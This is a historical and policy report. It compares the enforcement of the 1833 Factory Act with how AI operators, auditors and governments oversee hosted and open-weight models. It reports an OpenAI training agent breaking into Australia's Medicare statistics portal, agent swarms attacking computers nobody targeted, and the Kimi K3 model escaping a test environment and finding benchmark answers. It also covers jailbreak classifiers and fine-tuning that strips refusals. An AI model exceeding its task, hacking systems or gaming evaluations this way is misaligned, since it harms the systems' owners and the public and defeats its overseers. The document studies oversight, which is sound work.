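Child labour in cotton mills fell sharply once enforcement began. Tuttle gives the following figures, from an earlier historian, S. J. Chapman, for the share of workers under 13.

| Year | 1835 | 1838 | 1850 | 1856 | 1867 | 1869 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 13.4% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 8.8% | 10.4% |

The economic historian Clark Nardinelli gives the Act little credit for the long-run decline of child labour. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he concludes that new technology reduced employers' demand for children and that rising incomes reduced families' need to send them to work. He treats the Act as a tax on child labour that was small because fines were low and enforcement was weak. Suppose a child earned 3 shillings a week (156 shillings a year), and the employer had a one in ten chance each year of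 paying a £3 fine for employing that child illegally. The expected cost would be 6 shillings a year, or about 4 per cent of the child's wages.

Steam power is part of this explanation. Nardinelli (1980), in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts*, estimates that in 1835 the proportion of children was at least 50 percent higher in water-powered mills than in steam-powered ones, so it would have fallen as steam spread. Improved spinning mules also reduced it because they needed fewer child assistants. Galbi found that the share of young workers was already falling before 1833.

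But these changes were too gradual to explain the sudden drop between 1835 and 1838. Nardinelli cautiously estimates that children made up 14 per cent of workers in steam mills in 1835, though in Manchester the figure was 11 per cent. Even if every water mill had switched to steam at once, the share would not have fallen below 5 per cent. Wages also suggest that the Act had some effect. Witnesses told a parliamentary committee of 1837–38 that children old enough to work a full day had recently become scarce, and that their weekly pay had risen from 2s. 2d. to 4s. 8d. Employers would hardly have paid so much more for older children if they could have kept using younger ones at little risk.

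Some of the drop may not have been real, because the Act gave parents and employers a reason to pass off a 12-year-old as 13. Official figures could be badly wrong. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) traced individual children from factory age certificates and school registers to the 1851 census and found that the census under-reported children's factory employment by a third. Chapman used the inspectors' returns instead, so his figures do not necessarily have the same error.

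Neither side can easily explain the rise after 1850, since the Act was still in force and incomes were presumably not falling. A likely reason is that from 1844 children could work half a day and attend school for the other half, which let mills employ them legally in two sets. The law may have discouraged child labour at first and then made it easier to organise.

The evidence from mining supports Nardinelli better. The law restricted children's work much less in mines than in textile mills. Yet between 1851 and 1881 the share of workers under 15 fell from 13 to 6 per cent in mining, compared with 15 to 11 per cent in textiles. Compulsory schooling probably contributed to the later part of both declines. So the Act probably removed many young children from cotton mills in the 1830s, but it does not explain why child labour eventually disappeared.

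Nardinelli also argued that child labour was a sensible response by families to the Industrial Revolution. Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, questions whether a model of individual choice fits the decisions that sent small children into such places. Her objection is about whether the work was acceptable, so it would stand even if he were right about the Act's effect.

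### Did large mills want the law?

Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, gives a less charitable explanation of why Parliament acted. He argues that owners of large steam-powered mills favoured the rules because they burdened smaller, water-powered rivals. Water mills employed proportionately more children and made up time lost to droughts and floods by working longer afterwards, so a limit on hours hurt them more.

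The Act did let water mills make up lost time, but only up to three hours a week and within six months. A mill that stopped for one 69-hour week would have needed 23 weeks to make up the hours. A mill that stopped for two weeks could not have made up all the hours before the six months ended. This concession is weak evidence against Marvel, since it reduced the burden on water mills without removing it.

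The commission's remark about manufacturers who wanted to restrict their rivals supports Marvel more directly. But Martin says that most manufacturers were hostile or ambivalent in 1833, and that approval spread from the late 1840s, especially among large firms. The economist Nassau Senior attacked the Act in 1837, arguing that cotton mills had so much capital in machinery that they made their whole profit in the last hour of the day. His arithmetic was wrong, but by his reasoning the law threatened the firms that Marvel thinks wanted it.

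Large manufacturers did not start the campaign either. Its leaders included Richard Oastler, a Tory opponent of slavery, and the MPs Michael Sadler and Lord Ashley. According to UK Parliament, campaigners openly compared mill workers with slaves. They wanted a ten-hour day, and many workers hoped it would shorten adults' hours too. Manufacturers demanded a new inquiry after Sadler's committee collected damning evidence, and the resulting Act kept a twelve-hour day for everyone aged 13 to 17. Marvel's argument therefore explains the law's form better than it explains why Parliament passed a law at all.

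The motives behind the Act are also hard to infer from which mills it hurt, because it would have hurt many of the same owners whether it was aimed at the cruellest employers or at small competitors. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, describes small mills and water mills as the worst for children and says they were already dying out in 1833.

### The Workshop Regulation Act

Inspectors oversaw Coventry's cottage factories because their looms ran on steam, but most home workers used no power. In the 1860s a government commission found that the Factory Acts covered only 4,063 of the about 120,000 people employed in the hosiery trade. Some mothers made small children stitch late into the night, pinning them to their knees and slapping them to keep them awake. Children started work in straw-plaiting schools at three or even younger. The commissioners concluded that small workplaces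 needed supervision more than large ones, and that regulating only the large ones would reward the worst employers.

Parliament extended the Factory Acts to six more trades in 1864. In 1867 it extended them to many others and to any manufacturer with at least 50 workers, and passed the Workshop Regulation Act for smaller workplaces. That Act counted even a room at home where parents employed their own children as a "workshop". But it applied only if the employer had a right to enter or control the room. A merchant had no such right over an outworker's kitchen, so the Act did not cover much of the putting-out system.

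| | Factory Act, 1833 | Workshop Regulation Act, 1867 |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforced it | Government inspectors | Town councils and other local authorities |
| Right of entry | Whenever the mill was working | With a magistrate's order, valid for 48 hours |
| Records of age and hours | Age certificates and registers | None |
| When people aged 13 to 17 could work | 5.30 a.m. to 8.30 p.m. | 5 a.m. to 9 p.m. |

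The new Act thus repeated the mistake of allowing a short working day within a longer permitted period, and it gave local officers no records they could use to detect long hours. To get a magistrate's order to enter a workshop, these officers had to show reasonable cause to suspect an offence before they had seen inside. Factory inspectors could enter workshops freely but could not prosecute.

Most councils did nothing. Some councillors owned workshops, and others feared that voters would punish them for interfering. One manufacturer on a local board told a factory inspector that any official who gave information about workshops would be dismissed. Sheffield refused to enforce the Act, and Birmingham and Liverpool took no action. But the small silk town of Leek appointed a Mr Farrow, who reported every month and accounted for the schooling of every child in its workshops. An authority could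 therefore inspect small workplaces if it was willing to pay for it.

In 1871 Parliament gave the job to the factory inspectors. They now had 110,000 places under their control, up from 30,000 in 1867. Martin counts 35 sub-inspectors in 1868. If that number had stayed the same, each would have had more than 3,000 places to visit, or about a year's work at ten a day. The inspectors complained that they could not find all the workshops, that years would pass between visits, and that the factories were becoming less orderly while they searched.

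### Did regulation push work into homes?

From 1878 the law gave employers a reason to use places that inspectors could not easily reach. Many of its rules did not apply to family workshops or to workshops that employed women but no one under 18. Hutchins and Harrison point out that an employer with twenty adults and one youth could escape the factory inspector's sanitary rules by dismissing the youth. In 1888 a House of Lords committee investigated "sweating", meaning long hours in filthy rooms for wages that barely kept people alive. It heard that the worst cases were in the kinds of workshop that Parliament had exempted.

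This shows that regulation failed to reach the worst places, but not that it had created them. Sweated work existed long before 1878, and the clothing trades had other reasons to use it. In the 1860s a witness said that steam-powered sewing would spread only if outdoor labour became scarce, because sewing by hand was often cheaper. Showing that the law moved work would require comparing how much work left regulated trades with how much left unregulated ones, and Hutchins and Harrison don't give those figures. In cotton spinning, at least, the machines made a return to home production unlikely.

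From 1891 Parliament tried to trace home workers through their employers. Employers in selected trades had to keep lists of their outworkers, and from 1895 they had to send these lists to the factory inspectors twice a year. But the local sanitary officers responsible for the homes did not receive the lists automatically, and in London an outworker often lived in a different district from her employer.

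Inspectors did not need to make this search for mills, because they knew where the mills were and could see many workers in one visit. But mills had been just as easy to find between 1802 and 1833, when owners broke the law with little risk. Gathering workers together made inspection easier, but it protected the workers only after Parliament had paid inspectors who did not depend on the owners and had given those inspectors a right of entry and rules they could check.

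## Hosted AI models and who checks their operators

Companies supply AI models in two main ways. Some publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run it. Others keep the weights on computers they control and let people use the model over the internet. The second kind is a hosted model, and the company that runs it is the operator. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are hosted.

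Every request to a hosted model passes through the operator's computers, so the operator can watch how people use the model. Outsiders can see much less of what the operator does, which includes running models privately to train and test them.

### From prompt to answer

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to find a security flaw in some code. She first needs an account, so the operator has her email address or telephone number, and often a payment record. Her question, or prompt, then goes through automated checks. Many of these are classifiers, small models that sort text into categories such as ordinary coding, fraud or weapons. The main model may also decline, because its developer trained it to refuse certain requests. Another classifier may check the answer as the model produces it and cut it off partway.

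The operator normally keeps a record of the exchange. For customers who built on its models in 2025, OpenAI stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default so that it could look for abuse. If the checks flag an account, an employee may read some of the record and decide whether to warn the customer, limit the account or ban it.

Software has to do most of the checking because there are so many requests, and it misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping people make weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of prompts designed to defeat Claude's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but also blocked an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic.

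At those rates, if 1,000 of every 10 million requests were harmful, the classifiers would block about 956 of them, along with 38,000 harmless requests. Only one blocked request in 41 would be harmful, so an operator can't sensibly ban everyone whose request it blocks.

The operator can also change a hosted model for all its users at once, limit a feature to certain customers or countries, or withdraw the model altogether. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began restoring the old version three days later, which it could do because nobody else had a copy of the flawed one. But central control had also let OpenAI give the flawed version to everyone, after most of its own tests had looked good.

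Operators of hosted models cannot see everything that passes through their systems. Some business customers have an exemption called zero data retention, under which the operator does not store their prompts and answers. A hospital or a bank may have good reasons to want this. Automated checks can still run while the model is answering, but investigators cannot go back to the exchange weeks later, once they know what to look for.

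Other harmful uses leave nothing suspicious in the text. A polite letter asking for payment may come from a small business or a swindler, and a program that lists the computers on a network is useful to both the network's administrator and an intruder. The operator sees the text but not what the customer does with it, and it cannot take back an answer after giving it.

### Why the leading models are hosted

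In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 models through an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. Its announcement, *OpenAI API*, gave three reasons for not publishing the models' weights. First, sales would help pay for research. Second, few companies could run such large models, so smaller businesses would gain more from the API than from the weights. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse it had not foreseen, but it could not recall a model once it was published.

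The point about size was serious at the time. The largest GPT-3 model had 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing them took eleven of the 32-gigabyte chips then common in data centres. The point is weaker now because businesses can rent the computers they need to run large open-weight models.

All three reasons favoured hosting, so OpenAI's choice does not show which mattered most. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have done the same, since customers who have the weights do not need to pay the developer for each request.

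Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, made a more general case for hosting in *Structured access* (2022). Debates about dangerous AI research had mostly concerned information, and whether developers should publish their code and models or keep them secret. Shevlane pointed out that software is also a tool, which people can use without possessing it, so a developer can offer the safe uses of a model while withholding the dangerous ones. To do that, the developer must limit what users can ask the model to do and prevent them from altering it to remove those limits. Both are much easier when the model runs on the developer's computers.

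This argument works best when safe and dangerous requests look different. It also makes the developer the judge of which uses are acceptable. Shevlane recognised that structured access needed better institutions as well as better technology.

By 2025 and 2026 companies were stressing another reason, to protect their models from distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities at much less cost than developing them from scratch. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most operators forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

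In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic argued that the copies might lack Claude's safeguards and so spread dangerous abilities. It also had an obvious commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its product.

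Hosting gives only partial protection against distillation, because the answers that customers pay for are also what a competitor needs to train its own model. But hosting lets the operator notice the copying and close the accounts. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, its competitors could have generated as many answers as they liked on their own computers, and Anthropic would have had no record of them.

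### What operators caught and when

Operators publish reports about people they have banned. Two cases show how much can happen first.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by users of Claude Code, its programming agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the organisations affected. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), it attributed the activity to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

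Many of the individual requests looked like routine security work, and their purpose became clear only from the pattern across them. Anthropic could reconstruct that pattern because it had the records. But its monitoring did not prevent the first intrusions, and the victims learned of them only after Anthropic began investigating.

OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT declined. The user later asked it to edit reports on covert online operations, which indicated that a campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's investigators matched the descriptions in the reports to real posts and banned the account.

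The refusal in this case did not stop the campaign. The stored record was more useful, because OpenAI and then the public learned from it about an operation that mostly took place elsewhere. However, OpenAI learned of the operation only because the user kept confiding in ChatGPT.

Cyber security is especially awkward for operators because network defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In *Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), OpenAI announced that it would offer stronger abilities to people who had verified their identity and to approved teams. Its safeguards might block the same request from anyone else. In April 2026 it gave vetted defenders alone a version of its model that was more willing to do security work. OpenAI warned that customers with zero data retention might face limits on using this version, because it could not see what they were doing.

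Checking identities lets an operator relax its rules for a hospital's security team without relaxing them for everyone. It also makes a ban harder to evade, because a person cannot replace a verified identity as easily as an email address. But an operator can know who its customers are without knowing what they intend to do, and researchers without an employer or recognised documents may struggle to qualify.

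### Why bans do not reveal what operators miss

The number of bans, like the number of convictions for short reeling, does not measure the share of offenders caught. An operator that bans 1,000 accounts may have caught 80 per cent of 1,250 abusers or 5 per cent of 20,000. Misuse reports are even less informative, because companies choose which cases to describe.

An operator could estimate the number it misses by comparing two methods of detection. Suppose that in one month its classifiers find 200 abusive accounts, tips from outside find 50, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The classifiers have then found 20 of the 50 accounts that outsiders reported, or 40 per cent. If they find the same share of all abusive accounts, the total is

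*N = (200 × 50) ÷ 20 = 500*

The two methods together have found 230 of an estimated 500 accounts, so about 270 remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an account no more likely to be on the other. If both methods mainly catch careless people, the true total is higher than 500. People who misuse answers that look harmless may never appear on either list.

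Operators can also test their systems by planting accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse and counting how many the system catches. This only measures how well the system detects the misuse they thought to imitate. With either method, only the operator has the necessary records, so the public has to rely on what the operator reports or on someone the operator lets in.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

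The case that did most to raise the question of who checks the operators came in June 2026, when one of OpenAI's own agents broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Monitoring customers did not help, because no customer was involved.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

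According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the breach happened while it was training an internal model without the safeguards it applied to its public products.

OpenAI had a record of what the agent had done, but nobody looked at it in time. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review followed a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of agents in that incident attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

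On 10 September OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions, and said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. The agency's staff did not see the email until the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

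The delay therefore had three parts, with different causes.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not found the breach in its own records |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning was moving through the government |

*OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained the second delay by saying it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Waiting for the full facts is reasonable when nothing depends on the timing, but Services Australia could not repair a weakness it did not know about, and someone else might have found it in the meantime. Services Australia was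 also slow. According to Bot Mutiny, which draws on reports in *The Guardian*, the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the original email had offered a briefing.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney in October to answer questions at a parliamentary inquiry. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

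The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). He was concerned that a similar failure elsewhere might be much more serious.

### What Australia proposes

In November 2026 Albanese's government announced plans for an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies that broke mandatory safety rules, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents "rapidly". The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that the rules would cover every stage of a model's development as well as its release. A law covering only products on sale would not have applied to the agent that entered the portal.

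A duty to report would have dealt with only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within three days of discovering it, Australia would have known by 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach happened. To discover breaches sooner, a company has to check its own agents while they are running or soon afterwards. A strict reporting deadline could discourage it from checking, unless the law also penalised it for failing to check.

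The government's review of the incident proposed a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Under that rule, a company could not defend itself just by saying it had not known. It is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

Whether the checks work will also depend on who carries them out. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test these models and how it would judge their competence.

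### Auditors by the end of December

The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord gave no dates, but the companies and the White House agreed on some in early December.

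Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each AI company is to do. By 31 December 2026, it is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review the company's compliance.

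The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has done what it promised, but they mostly concern setting things up, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The standards are due a month after the auditors, so the auditors may start with nothing to measure a company against. Because the standards are internal, an auditor could find that a company had fully followed them even if they were weak. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the original accord as an instruction to "police yourselves".

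A company that hires its own auditor can usually replace the auditor too. Public companies also choose their auditors, but the law requires those audits and sets rules for them. An auditor under the accord has only the company's promise to rely on. But six competitors now have the same deadlines, so it will be obvious if one has no auditor in January.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei wants the law to require more than this. In his September essay, he proposed embedded evaluators, people from an outside body who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. They would check that the company kept to its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He names METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable body.

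An auditor who reads records at the end of the year judges a company largely by the documents it has kept, whereas an embedded evaluator can watch the work being done. In the Medicare case, an embedded evaluator would have had a good chance of hearing about the breach once OpenAI's security team had written it up, and might have pressed the company to tell Australia before September. The evaluator would have been much less likely to find the breach in June, when it was one run among billions.

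Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a possible law in November with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a more general slowing of progress at the frontier. He opposes stopping development altogether. He says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But the company admits them by choice, and until a law requires them it could presumably stop.

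Companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, so an undetected fault in one model could affect its successor before anyone has studied the first. To limit this kind of self-improvement, Amodei proposes a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop another, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. He also suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. The pause would give evaluators time to study the new model, though whether two or three months is enough depends on how good their tests are.

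### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term describes regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by keeping out competitors. Marvel made a similar charge about the people who owned large steam mills in 1833.

If evaluators, tests and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $200 million would spend 10 per cent. Anthropic also has a lead to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

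The charge is weaker against some parts of the plan than others. A 90-day pause would apply to Anthropic's own strongest models. If Anthropic were four months ahead of a competitor and both had to wait, it would keep its lead, but it would lose ground to any developer the law didn't cover. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for limits on the same day. That makes a scheme to benefit Anthropic alone less likely, although rules can also favour the largest companies as a group. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, nevertheless describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

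Amodei's motives would matter less if the law were well designed. Congress could exempt developers whose models are far from the frontier, which would spare small competitors much of the burden. It could also have a public body choose and pay the evaluators, and let those evaluators report incidents directly to the government. Sacks's charge would be stronger if the law left those choices to the companies.

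## Open-weight AI models and the controls that remain

On 4 November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model. For the previous twelve days people could use it only as a hosted model. Moonshot put the files on Hugging Face so that anyone could run the model independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Users can also alter an open-weight model such as K3.1 Pro.

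### What Moonshot gave up

Moonshot still runs K3.1 Pro in its own apps and sells access to it, and it has the same control over those services as any operator. It has no such control over a downloaded copy, so it cannot read the user's prompts, ban the user or get the file back. If Moonshot finds a fault and publishes a corrected version, people can keep using the old one. They can also train their copies further, which can weaken or remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

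Moonshot could still ask Hugging Face to take the files down, enforce its licence in court, or withhold the weights of its next model. A takedown would stop new downloads only from Hugging Face, and withholding the next model's weights would not affect K3.1 Pro.

The model's size limits who can run it. 问舟 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that it has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would still fill 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who want to use K3.1 Pro therefore have to rent computers or pay a company that hosts it. Smaller open-weight models can run on a laptop or even a phone without anyone else knowing.

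### Leaving hacking out of the training data

A developer can first limit an open-weight model when choosing its training data. Users can undo the model's refusals more easily than they can teach it something it never learned.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as its predecessor, K3, with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves an existing model, largely by rewarding it for completing tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's report that the model got steadily better at hacking as this training continued. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data and security exercises among the tasks. It removed both before training the version it released, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

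Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version 81 per cent, and K3 33.3 per cent.

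The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released version kept five sixths of the improvement over K3. An attacker can also try more than three times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a fourth would raise the released model's score to 89 per cent, close to the 90.5 per cent the model scored before the cuts. The model would probably fail some tasks however often it tried, so the true gain would be smaller.

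Filtering has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without documents on dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). They did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

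The two results are compatible if filtering removes facts more easily than skills. A model that has never read about a particular pathogen lacks the details, but finding a flaw in a program takes much the same ability as debugging. The biology models were also about 400 times smaller than K3.1 Pro, so they may be weak evidence of what a much larger model could work out for itself.

Only the developer sees what the training data included and what was filtered out. Maier points out that Moonshot gave no general account of K3.1 Pro's data, so outsiders can test the finished model but cannot check how thoroughly Moonshot filtered the data.

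### Testing before the files spread

A developer can let outsiders look for dangers after launching a hosted version of a model and before publishing its weights. K3 launched on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July. In that interval, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested K3's hacking ability.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 well behind the leading American hosted models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the leading models did so in 20 tasks on average. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model most capable of hacking. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no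 defenders. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The institutes could publish a warning but had no power to delay Moonshot's release. The way Moonshot hosted the model also prevented them from running some of their tests. Their result was out of date three months later, when K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many of Moonshot's own hacking tasks. Constantin notes that K3 drew scrutiny in August, when its weights were already public, for escaping a closed test environment and finding a benchmark's answers online.

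Testing a model only as its developer built it can also understate what it will be able to do once users alter it. OpenAI tried to allow for this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes. The altered copy was still less capable than OpenAI's hosted model o3. This test is more relevant for weights that anyone can alter, but it depends on the developer being at least as good at altering the model as the most determined person who would misuse it.

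### What a licence can enforce

Developers publish weights under a licence that sets conditions on their use. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone use, alter, sell and republish the model free of charge, provided they obey the law. But a company that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over twelve months. Very large products must also display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to a company that uses K3 only internally.

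The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold comically low, because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot therefore has some bargaining power over the main hosts. It could refuse an agreement with a host that ignored abuse, though the terms seem designed more to bring in revenue than to prevent harm.

Moonshot can find out whether a large company is selling K3 and sue it for breaching the licence. But it cannot detect a criminal who runs K3 on rented computers, and the licence will not deter someone who is already planning to break into a bank.

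### Download sites

Hugging Face can remove a model's files, or require people to identify themselves before downloading them. It knows how often people download a file and, if it requires accounts, who they are, but not what they do with the model afterwards.

Taking down a model's weights works only if it happens before many people have copies. Meta learned this in early 2023, when it offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone posted them publicly within about a week. K3's licence lets anyone who has its files republish them, so removing them from one site would mainly inconvenience people until they found another site.

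### Companies that host open-weight models

A company that runs K3.1 Pro on its own computers and sells access to it becomes the model's operator, and can police its customers much as OpenAI does. Such companies probably handle much of the model's use because it is so large.

But several companies can host the same model, and if even one doesn't screen for abuse, people with bad intentions can use that one. Each host also sees only what its own customers do. Someone who splits an attack between three hosts may look harmless to all of them, and the developer has no central record that would show the pattern. A host that screens heavily may also lose honest customers, since some choose open-weight models to avoid having anyone read their prompts.

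### Computing suppliers

Customers who want to run the model themselves can rent computers from a cloud company. The cloud company knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long, but usually not what the chips are doing. Running K3.1 Pro to attack a business looks much like running it to answer customers' questions. Cloud companies can more easily notice someone training a huge new model, which takes thousands of chips for weeks.

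Governments already regulate these suppliers, but for another purpose. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies had been able to rent time abroad on chips that they could not import.

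The rule targets Chinese companies' access to computing, not misuse by people who download their models. It may make it harder for Moonshot to train a successor to K3.1 Pro, but it doesn't affect a European criminal who rents a few servers to run the existing model.

The United States has a lot of influence at this point of control. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. That influence matters most for deciding who can build large models, and less once the weights are public, because using a model takes far less computing than training it.

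### Laws against the harm itself

Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever tools the intruder uses. Police and prosecutors do not need to know which model wrote the attack, and the law puts no burden on people who use the same model honestly.

Prosecution depends on someone noticing the crime and finding the culprit. The police start from the victim's computers. If the attacker used a hosted model, its operator may have a record that identifies the account, but a model run on the attacker's own machine leaves evidence of its use only on that machine. Many attackers also live in countries that will not arrest them.

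AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that China has proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. These controls could influence what Chinese developers publish, but they would be hard to apply to a general model that can write malicious software, find vulnerabilities and write ordinary programs.

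### How far behind open-weight models are

Hosted models are still more capable, which gives defenders some time before anyone can download an equivalent. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures this lead in days. For each open-weight model, he finds the first date a publicly available hosted model had matched its score on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights.

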